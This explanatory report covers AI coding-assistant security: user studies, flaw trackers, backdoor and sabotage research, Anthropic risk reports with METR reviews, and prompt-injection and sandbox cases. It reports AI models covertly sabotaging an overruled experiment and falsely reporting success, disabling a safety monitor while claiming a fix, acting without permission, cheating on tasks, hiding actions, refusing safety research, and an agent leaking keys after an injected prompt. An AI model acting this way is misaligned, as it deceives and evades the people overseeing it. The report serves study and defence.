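Perry and colleagues asked 47 people to complete five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. According to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts wrote more secure code.

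Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, some of them with an AI assistant. The assisted students produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Schreiber and Tippe describe the result more favourably, saying that the assisted group wrote more secure code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) calls the conclusions of the two experiments "partly conflicting".

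Much of the conflict probably comes from the tasks. Perry's were about security, so an assistant that suggested a common but unsafe method could make the answer insecure. Sandoval's shopping list was an ordinary program whose safety depended on handling memory carefully, which students often get wrong without any help, so an assistant could make little difference. Both experiments also had only a few dozen participants, which is enough to detect only fairly large effects.

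Similar studies have since tested professionals with newer tools. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks that required ready-made security functions. GitHub Copilot helped them write correct code but didn't significantly improve security, and participants often overlooked security or overestimated how secure their code was. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them work with AI assistants. The assistants' code tended to work but lack security measures unless the engineers asked for them. More experienced engineers didn't reliably do better.

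The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found has now also appeared among professionals. Neither of the newer studies repeated the 2023 tasks, so they can't show whether a current model would have changed those results.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Another approach starts from published security flaws. Georgia Tech's security laboratory, SSLab, scanned 46,831 advisories, which are public notices that describe a vulnerability. Its public tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*, counted 78 vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding tools between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, of which 43 were rated high or critical.

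The method works backwards from the repair. Suppose the expense tool were a public project and somebody published an advisory about version A. The tracker would find the commit that added the missing condition, then search the project's history for the commit that introduced the faulty query. According to the Vibe Security Radar methodology page, the tracker checks that earlier commit for traces of any of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. If it finds one, a language model judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability. The tracker has to check the earlier commit because agents write repairs too, so an AI tool's name on a repair doesn't show who made the mistake.

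Some of the listed flaws are the kind that static analysis tends to miss. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, used the sender's display name to decide whether to accept a message, but senders could change that name. This flaw, which has since been fixed, was like version A's: a mistake about who should be allowed to do what.

The count is almost certainly too low. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix that the tracker could use, and it can't examine closed-source software. It also misses code from AI tools that leave no trace. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that Copilot's inline suggestions leave none, while Claude Code always leaves a signature. So Claude Code's prominence in the list is not evidence that its code is worse. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories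 and relied heavily on AI-written code, but its developers had removed most traces of AI, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. This is an informed guess based on projects such as OpenClaw. The count may also include some false positives, since the history search can pick the wrong commit and the model can misclassify a borderline case.

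When the count stood at 74, Zhao told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that it was a lower bound and not a ratio. The team couldn't detect AI involvement in the other advisories, but those may also include AI mistakes. Dividing the current count of 78 by 46,831 therefore doesn't show that AI causes fewer than 0.2% of vulnerabilities. The count also can't show that AI-written code is less secure than human code, because nobody knows how much code of each kind there was to search.

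The monthly number of published flaws rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, compared with about 18 in the whole of the 2025 period. The number could have risen even if AI-written code was no less secure than before. More tools may have begun to sign their commits, more people may have been looking for flaws, and the amount of AI-written code was growing. Zhao said that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month of early 2026.

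### Flaws per line and total flaws

The number of new flaws is the flaw rate multiplied by the amount of new code. Suppose a company's programmers write 100,000 lines a year by hand. At the rate that Mao and colleagues measured for human code, CodeQL would raise 52 high-risk alerts. If the company adopts AI tools and its output rises eightfold to 800,000 lines, CodeQL would raise 411 alerts at the rate for AI-written code. The company would have about eight times as many alerts to deal with, even though the code is no worse per line.

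Modest improvements in the models wouldn't cancel this out. If the rate halved, the company would still have about 206 alerts, four times as many as before. To keep the total at 52, the rate would have to fall by seven-eighths.

Eight times as many flaws doesn't always mean eight times the danger, because some of the new code may replace older code and remove its flaws, and some may be tests or internal scripts that no outsider can reach. But a rate per line can also make AI-written code look safer than it is. If a model takes 200 lines to build a feature that a person would build in 100, the same number of flaws per line means twice as many per feature. Mao and colleagues also found that AI-written files contain more comments, which would lower the rate if the line count includes them. Human code contained about twice the proportion of duplicated lines, so a single human mistake may have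 produced several alerts.

A company's AI-written code could therefore be as secure as the code its staff wrote by hand, and the company could still have several times as many vulnerabilities to find each year.

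## Can a model plant a flaw on purpose, and do models do so?

Models can plant flaws on purpose when people instruct or train them to, and some of those flaws get past a reviewer. It is harder to establish how often models plant flaws without being told to. In two sets of simulations published in 2026, most models did no secret sabotage, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 11 of 20 runs of one scenario. Flaw counts from benchmarks and public repositories don't show whether the flaws were deliberate.

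### Three explanations for one bad line

Version A of the expense tool shows every team's spending to every employee because its query lacks a condition. If a model wrote that query, the omission may have been an honest mistake. The task was to produce a total, and nothing in it concerned who should see the result.

Training may instead have given the model a tendency to leave such conditions out. Somebody could have poisoned the training data by adding examples that teach a harmful habit, or could have trained a finished model further and passed it on. Training can also create a bad habit that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists possible sources of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what a developer intended. One heading covers both a backdoor that comes from poisoned data and a model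 that learns to cheat on coding tests during training and then cheats in real work.

Or the model might have a goal of its own and leave the condition out because the gap would later let it read data it otherwise couldn't. It would then have a reason to make the omission look like an oversight, and to behave well whenever somebody seemed to be checking.

A developer would repair the query the same way in all three cases, but the remaining risk would differ. If the omission was an honest mistake, searching for similar ones may be enough. If it came from a trained-in tendency, everything the model wrote under similar conditions is suspect, and a clean result from a test without those conditions gives little reassurance. If the model was pursuing a goal, the developer can't fully trust the tests either.

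Some real cases fit none of these neatly. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its environment were real. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic explained that the model "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This mistake about its situation shows no sign of a hidden purpose, but it is quite unlike forgetting a line of code. A person can also ask a model for a backdoor, in which case the intention is the person's. Anthropic's risk reports exclude such misuse.

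### Testing ability

Anthropic's April report separates two conditions for harm, that a model attempts something harmful and that the attempt succeeds. Researchers test the first by giving a model an opportunity to commit sabotage without telling it to, and the second by telling it to commit sabotage and checking whether it succeeds without being caught. A model that behaves well in the first test may have no tendency to sabotage, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

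Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early test of ability, using models that are now obsolete. One model, the Attacker, tried to slip bugs into a codebase while another, the Defender, reviewed its work. The Attacker won only if several bugs with serious consequences stayed in the codebase for two simulated weeks without looking suspicious enough to prompt a closer look. It won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% of the time against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had set the rules to favour the Attacker and didn't regard either result as a strong sign of danger.

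Each of those figures depends on both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it. A better reviewer cut the Attacker's success rate to a tenth, so the same writing model could be a serious risk at one company and a minor one at another. Models have since become better at both writing and reviewing code, and the 2024 figures can't show which skill has improved faster.

More recent results also leave the question open. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention, when told to do so. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic told METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's performance. But METR expected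 that further training could raise the score. Opus 4.6 did badly on another test, in which a model had to misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it before release. Anthropic had little confidence in that result because it didn't think the test had drawn out the model's full ability. METR's own preliminary results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring.

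### Flaws that someone trained in

The best-known demonstration of a trained-in tendency is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure or exploitable code depending on the year given in the prompt. The standard safety training of the time failed to remove the behaviour from their most persistent models. The experiment showed that such a tendency could survive safety training, but it gave no evidence that any released model had one, because the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately.

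Researchers call this kind of hidden trigger a backdoor too, but it is in the model's learned parameters, not in source code. A company could read every line of its codebase and find only the flawed code that the model produced when the trigger appeared, not the backdoor itself.

In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a pattern of this kind in a model already in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China, even though the topics had nothing to do with the programming task. This isn't evidence that anyone intended the flaws, and CrowdStrike suggested that the pattern could be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow political rules. The user gets vulnerable code either way, but a deliberate trigger would probably be harder to find by accident,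 since whoever planted it would choose a cue that ordinary prompts rarely contain.

Both of those cases involve models that write code in answer to a prompt. *Kerkoporta* (November 2026) extends the threat to coding agents. The researchers trained hidden triggers into agents. These triggers stayed dormant in ordinary use but reliably produced the attacker's chosen actions when activated, and they worked in different codebases and in several leading agent applications. By the end of training, the attacked models had lost little or none of their ordinary coding ability, so a company that compared models only on performance would have no warning.

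Training a modern model on a few poisoned examples was not enough for the attack to work, and the extra steps it needed make it harder to carry out. Users who download a model from a source they can't verify are the most exposed. *Kerkoporta* therefore recommends checking where a model came from, testing its behaviour in the application that will run it, and limiting what it can access. Limiting access defends against runtime risk, because the triggered agents issued commands directly and could do harm before anybody had any code to review.

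### An audit of three saboteurs

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested whether their usual pre-release checks would catch a model trained to do harm. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three were trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, making damaging changes to code or giving unhelpful answers. The other two were harmless. The saboteurs learned from real records of internal work, and they mostly behaved normally on tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

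An AI auditing agent put the five models through simulated tasks and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary for each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, was not told which models were saboteurs and had two hours to decide. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor stop detecting anything and reported that the problem was fixed.

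The automated agent on its own clearly exposed only one of the three. It individually flagged nearly all the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. Bowman found that evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. Backdoors raise the same difficulty, since one planted line among thousands of good ones barely changes an average. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

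The saboteurs were "overt", meaning that nobody had trained them to hide their sabotage or to recognise an audit. Some stated their intentions in their reasoning. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more to find. The researchers say that harder tests should use models that do slightly poor work instead of causing obvious damage, conceal their aims, or behave well when they notice a test. So although a clean audit is good evidence that a model is not a clumsy saboteur, it is much weaker evidence against a careful one.

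### What models do without instructions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has looked for sabotage in models that nobody trained to commit it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had to help with safety research. Each task gave it a chance to underperform in ways that would leave an AI model less restricted. In some scenarios the research concerned the tested model itself, which might have given it a motive for sabotage.

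The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some runs, but all those that people checked were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. Refusals can be a nuisance, but unlike sabotage, they don't mislead staff into thinking the work has been done.

Like most tests of propensity, this one relies on the models behaving as they would in real work. Even when not asked about it, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. All the models were poor at telling ordinary coding sessions from the institute's simulations of them, but the sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, probably because the tasks were unusual. Souly and colleagues add that a model might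 sabotage work only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, or only after a trigger that the tests didn't include.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did find covert sabotage. The study placed 12 models in a fictional AI company, where each was responsible for running an experiment. The company's records showed that the project leader had overruled the model's objection to the experiment. In the published example, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the work so that the experiment had no effect, then reported that it had finished normally. It admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

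Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly and eight times openly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in their 200 runs, but many of them stopped or altered the experiment without permission and said so. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs. Open interference is still a problem for whoever is in charge, but they can at least reverse it.

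These numbers don't give a rate for real workplaces. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in versions that nobody tried. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the method the researchers used for their error bars, a model with no covert cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, and Gemini's could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, which it did more often than any other model.

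It is also debatable whether the goal was Gemini's own, because the researchers wrote the story in which it had already objected, and the model may partly have been continuing that role. But a company's real records could contain a similar disagreement, and the false report would mislead its staff whatever caused it. The sabotage undermined an experiment rather than opening a security hole, so it is evidence that a model may hide a change to code but only indirect evidence about backdoors. Outside fictional scenarios, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project, according to the Office of Rep. Casar, but did so to solve a cybersecurity test.

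### Anthropic's argument about backdoors

Anthropic uses its own models to write much of its code, so it has to consider whether one of them could plant a flaw to help a later model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, examines eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe. In the third, the model puts backdoors into Anthropic's systems to help future misaligned models.

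Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 would need few actions to plant a useful backdoor in the company's systems, but that those actions would be difficult. The backdoor would have to make the systems drastically easier to compromise than their existing vulnerabilities already do. It would also have to be relatively hard for staff to notice and relatively easy for a later model to find. These last two requirements conflict, because staff with good tools may also find a gap that a later model can find easily. A later model could be so much more capable than the staff that it finds a backdoor they can't, but it would then probably find its own way in and gain little from the backdoor. Opus 4.6 would therefore need considerable strategic skill, many attempts or both.

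Three factors count against success, and Anthropic rates each as moderate:

- **No observed propensity.** Anthropic's tests found no consistent goals that would lead to many such attempts. They included simulated opportunities to tamper with important internal code, and the model didn't take them. Anthropic accepts that unusual circumstances might set off misbehaviour, but thinks it unlikely that the result would be competent and consistently subtle.
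- **Monitoring and review.** Staff see much of the model's work as they use it, and automated systems check some of its activity and its pull requests. Security-relevant code gets more consistent review than early research code.
- **Ordinary security infrastructure.** Limits on network traffic, for example, could stop someone from using a backdoor even if nobody had found it.

Anthropic adds that it would need to catch only a fairly small share of attempts. In discussing a related pathway, it explains that one discovery would lead staff to search for the others. This argument is much weaker when there are few attempts. If checks catch 5% of planted flaws, each independently of the rest, the chance of catching at least one in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 92% for 50 attempts, 23% for five and 5% for one.

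A model that needs 50 attempts will almost certainly be caught. If it needs only one or two, Anthropic has to rely much more on the model's lack of skill, its lack of motive and the other security measures. Assuming that the attempts are independent can also overstate the chance of detection, because reviewers who don't recognise a certain kind of flaw may miss it all 50 times.

### METR's review

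METR read the full report, including the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions. Under this trial arrangement, Anthropic could request redactions and could have vetoed publication. METR agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It also agreed that the backdoor pathway contributed little to catastrophic risk, and raised no significant objection to the reasoning on that point.

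Its main disagreement concerned the tests of the model's goals. METR thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the simulated scenarios as artificial, and that Anthropic had not examined how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also listed misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, it found 19 runs of its own programming tasks in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that the two sets of checks were not identical. Cheating on a task is far less serious than planting a backdoor, but METR took these cases as a sign that other bad behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

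METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

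Anthropic's case rests on four general claims. METR agreed or mostly agreed with three, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 very probably could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

The ratings partly explain why METR doubted this claim but accepted the conclusion about backdoors. For two other pathways, doing deliberately poor safety research and poisoning a later model's training data, Anthropic counted the lack of propensity as a strong factor, and METR said that this reliance weakened the argument. For backdoors, it is one of three moderate factors. The three are not fully separate, because a model that could hide its goals during testing might also be better at hiding a flaw from a reviewer, which would weaken two of the factors at once.

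METR also wrote that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones in its review of the March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). However, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that automates research, found that another Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion.

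Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of misalignment risks from agents inside their companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study focuses on rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's permission or control. A backdoor could help an agent do that, but the study is not directly comparable to Anthropic's analysis of planted code.

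### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models stayed in the same category for most of a year:

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
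| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Current models, including the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating of sabotage risk. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but objected that a model might do harmful reasoning "instinctually", without making it obvious in the tests, though METR thought this unlikely. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that gave the risk as "low" when the body of the document said "very low".

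The August report came out on the 14th and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

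So finding a planted backdoor was not Anthropic's reason for raising the rating. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz considered "very low" misleading at best and leaned towards "medium". None of these labels has a precise numerical definition in the argument, so part of the dispute may be about what the labels mean.

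The incidents are still a reason to put less weight on the absence of warning signs, which was the basis for much of Anthropic's confidence. That absence is reassuring only if the company would notice such signs. The Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began the review that found it two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents took place in evaluations, where the checks may differ from those on Anthropic's internal code, so they don't show that a backdoor in that code would also have gone unnoticed for three months.

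### How much depends on covert ability?

Anthropic's August argument starts from the claim that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which means the ability to undermine the checks on them without leaving evidence. The claim supports much of what follows. As Mowshowitz recounts, Anthropic divides the risk into kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

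A model's ability to act covertly affects two of these terms. Anthropic estimates a low probability of dangerous misalignment partly because it has seen none, and a low probability that safeguards will fail partly because it expects them to detect an attempt. If models are better at hiding than Anthropic believes, both estimates are too low. If each should be ten times higher, the risk would be a hundred times higher, even with the same expected harm.

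Mowshowitz agrees that the claim is probably true for now, but doubts the value of the evidence for it. Most of that evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert ability might recognise a test and perform badly on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong about covert ability and that many of its other claims would then fail.

Anthropic had given a partial answer in February, when it thought that models were very unlikely to go from being unable to hide misalignment to hiding it perfectly without some failed attempts, and that somebody would notice those. This is plausible if models improve in small steps. In April, though, Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because Mythos Preview was a larger advance than previous releases. It also reported that early versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing.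 Anthropic linked the model's misbehaviour to attempts to complete difficult tasks and found no sign of a dangerous long-term goal. The discovery can be read as support for Anthropic's argument, because it caught the concealment, or as a reason for concern, because the models had begun to conceal things.

For the backdoor pathway, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as believing that it could find further safeguards and would pay for them "if required", and asks it to state in advance what those safeguards would be and what would make them necessary. This criticism is fair because Anthropic's argument depends on the model's limited ability, and the next model could lack that limit.

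### The mistakes that the argument leaves out

In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The April report excluded "honest mistakes", and according to Mowshowitz the August report does too. The April wording leaves out a model that follows its instructions but writes bad code, though it covers harm the model didn't intend if that harm was a side effect of a misaligned action, such as getting round a restriction to finish a task.

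It makes sense to analyse deliberate and careless flaws separately, because we learn little about a model's carelessness by testing its goals, and training it to be honest won't teach it to use parameterised queries. But Mowshowitz objects that the recent failures at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm, so an analysis focused on deliberate damage may miss the more likely cause of a serious accident.

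The exclusion matters especially for backdoors. A later misaligned model trying to access a company's systems would search for any vulnerability, accidental or planted. Anthropic allows for this in its argument that a planted backdoor must add much to the vulnerabilities already present. The more accidental flaws a codebase contains, the easier it already is to attack, and the less risk a planted backdoor adds.

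In the earlier example, a company's 800,000 lines of AI-written code would produce about 411 high-risk alerts. If a model planted one more flaw and the scanner detected it, there would be 412. The planted flaw might deserve more attention than all the others, because many of the 411 might be harmless in practice and a saboteur could choose a more damaging place for it. But the developers would have no way to tell from the scanner's report which flaw was planted.

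## What goes wrong when a program acts on a model's output?

Version B of the expense tool could do harm even if a company removed every flaw, planted or accidental, from its codebase, because the tool runs text from a model that isn't in the codebase. In the worst public cases, a model produced a damaging command, nothing stopped the program from carrying it out, and the program had permission to do far more than its task required.

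### From question to effect

Version B answers a question in five steps:

1. An employee types a question, such as "How much did this team spend in May?"
2. The program builds a prompt by adding its own instructions, a description of the database's tables and some sample expense records.
3. The model reads the prompt and returns text, which should be a database query.
4. The program sends that text to the database's interpreter, the software that reads a command and carries it out.
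5. The query takes effect. Usually the database returns a total, but a different query could change or delete records.

In the simplest failure, the model makes a mistake at step 3. It may add up the wrong month, or leave out the condition that limits the answer to the employee's own team. The interpreter won't catch either mistake, because it checks only that a query is valid.

The employee can also steer the model through the wording of the question, and other people can steer it through the sample records, because the model reads both. This is called prompt injection, and it can turn a harmless question into a harmful query.

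At step 4, the program may pass on the model's output without checking it, which OWASP calls improper output handling. A check could confirm that the query only reads data, uses only the expenses table and covers only the employee's own team. Other interpreters besides databases are also at risk. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man gives examples in which a web browser runs a script from a chatbot's answer, a server runs generated commands, and a program fetches an internal address that a model supplied.

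The damage at step 5 depends on what the program can do. OWASP calls too much power "excessive agency", which Timeplus, a data software company, summarises as too much functionality, permission or autonomy. Version B would have too much functionality if it could also send emails, too much permission if its account could delete records, and too much autonomy if it could make an irreversible change without anyone's approval. If it deleted the expenses table, unchecked output and excessive permission would both have contributed, and fixing either would have prevented the loss.

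In OWASP's 2026 edition, excessive agency rose and improper output handling fell. SC Media, a security news site, lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third and improper output handling tenth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* links the rise of excessive agency to applications that give models more tools. Improper output handling can still be a serious risk for version B despite its low rank, because the list also covers many applications whose output only goes to a human reader.

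The ranking also doesn't depend only on the number of incidents. OWASP says the edition is based on thousands of real-world incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Successful injections may be rare, or companies may often fail to recognise them.

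### Why flawless source code is not enough

Suppose reviewers read every line of version B's source code and find no errors. The program sends each question to the right model, passes the model's query to the database and displays the result. It can still show a manager a total of £9,000 for a team that spent £19,000, because the model writes the query and can get it wrong.

The model, the question and the records in the prompt can all change while the source code stays the same, so a developer investigating why the answers changed may find no difference in the code.

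A program that runs unchecked output has a flawed design, and a good reviewer would have said so. A better design would prevent the worst outcomes, but ordinary code can only check properties that a programmer can specify in advance, such as whether a query deletes anything. It has no general way to check that a query matches what the employee meant.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it has no remedy as reliable as the parameterised query. A model receives instructions and data together, and an injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence with no telltale punctuation to filter out.

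An injection is direct when the harmful instruction is in what the user types, and indirect when it is in other material the model reads. Suppose a contractor submits an expense claim whose description is worded as an instruction to the tool. Weeks later, a manager asks the tool a routine question, the program includes that claim among its sample records, and the model follows the description. The contractor never had access to the tool, and the manager did nothing wrong. The resulting query runs with the manager's permissions, which may be much wider than the contractor's.

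Checking the software that fetches material doesn't protect an agent from instructions hidden in the material. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a connector that lets an agent read projects on GitHub. The connector can pass every malware check and still deliver a document that contains hidden instructions. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may also save an injected instruction and read it again each time it starts. Dividing the work among several agents can help, because one can read untrusted material and pass on only the facts. It can also increase the risk if the main agent trusts the summary more than it would have trusted the original.

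### One harmful output in 10,000

A company might test version B, find that only one output in 10,000 is harmful, and consider that acceptable. Whether it is depends on how many requests the tool receives. If each output has a probability p of being harmful, the probability that it is harmless is 1 − p. For n independent outputs, the probability that all are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one harmful output is:

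1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company's model handles 10,000 requests a day and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output in a day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company would average one harmful output a day, and the chance of a week without any is about 0.1%. If the failure rate fell to one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output would be about 1% a day but 97% a year.

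A failure rate this low is also hard to confirm by testing. A tool that fails once in 10,000 times would pass 30,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time. So at the usual 95% confidence level, it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the claim that the rate is below one in 10,000. A hundred tests without a failure are compatible with a rate of nearly 3%.

The formula assumes that outputs fail independently, which is often untrue even without an attacker. Many employees may ask the same question at the end of a quarter, and if the model gets it wrong once, it will probably get it wrong repeatedly. The same average failure rate could then mean weeks without failures followed by hundreds in a day.

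The assumption fails completely when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one unusual wording always produces a harmful query, and employees happen to use it once in 10,000 questions. The failure rate is one in 10,000 for employees but 100% for an attacker who has found the wording. The company's test measured only how often ordinary questions cause harm.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 had a similar result. A researcher on its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, persuaded an employee to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions but included one to send stored access keys to an outside address. The agent sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user seems to want, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says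 a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Tests with many different attacks give much lower rates. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could learn from each. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% rate would give 9.5% after 100 attempts. The actual result may be lower because some targets are much harder to attack than others, or because of rounding, since a rate of 0.06% would give about 6%. A company that considers only the single-attempt figure will underestimate a patient attacker's chance of success by a factor of 50 or more.

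### Vulnerabilities in tools that run a model's output

NVIDIA's red team found a serious case of improper output handling in an internal tool much like version B. Staff asked questions about data in plain language, the PandasAI library had a model turn each question into Python code, and the application ran it. According to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, the library first filtered the code for dangerous operations. But the team could word a question so that the model's code reached those operations indirectly, through other libraries that the trusted libraries had loaded. Someone who was only supposed to be able to ask about data could therefore run commands on the computer that hosted the tool.

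The repair took several rounds. An outside researcher publicly reported an initial problem in April 2023. In June 2024, NVIDIA reported further problems to PandasAI's maintainers, who released changes the next month that stopped the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated. In November 2024, NVIDIA showed them that the filter could still be bypassed in other ways. The vulnerability received its public identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025. The maintainers also added a check that uses a language model to assess whether the code is safe, and an extension that runs the code in a container, separate from the rest of the application.

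NVIDIA prefers isolation to filtering because a filter has to recognise dangerous code before it runs, and there are endlessly many ways to write a program that does the same thing. As this history illustrates, an attacker needs only one version that the maintainers haven't blocked. A sandbox limits what any code can reach, so it doesn't need to recognise dangerous code. NVIDIA still recommends filters as an extra layer, since they stop careless attacks. It rates the risk as high when generated code runs alongside the application, medium when it runs in a container on the same machine, and low when it runs on a separate machine.

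Isolation would help version B less than it helped NVIDIA's tool. A sandbox could stop a harmful query from affecting the server, but version B's queries have to reach the expense database to be useful, so protecting the records depends on what the database account is allowed to do.

Data can also leave a working sandbox, as Anthropic acknowledged about a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent runs generated code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folder the user has chosen and a list of approved internet addresses. The list has to include Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could instruct the agent to upload the user's other files to that service, using an access key for the attacker's account. The software guarding the connection checked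 only the destination, which was on the list.

Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the user's own session credential. Approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there, including storing files in a stranger's account, but Anthropic had thought of the list only as a set of safe destinations.

Some vulnerabilities in these products don't involve the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run its own code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings file at startup, and those settings could include commands. Anthropic changed the program to read such files only after the user agrees. The flaw was an ordinary one in the program's source code, and a reviewer could have found it before release.

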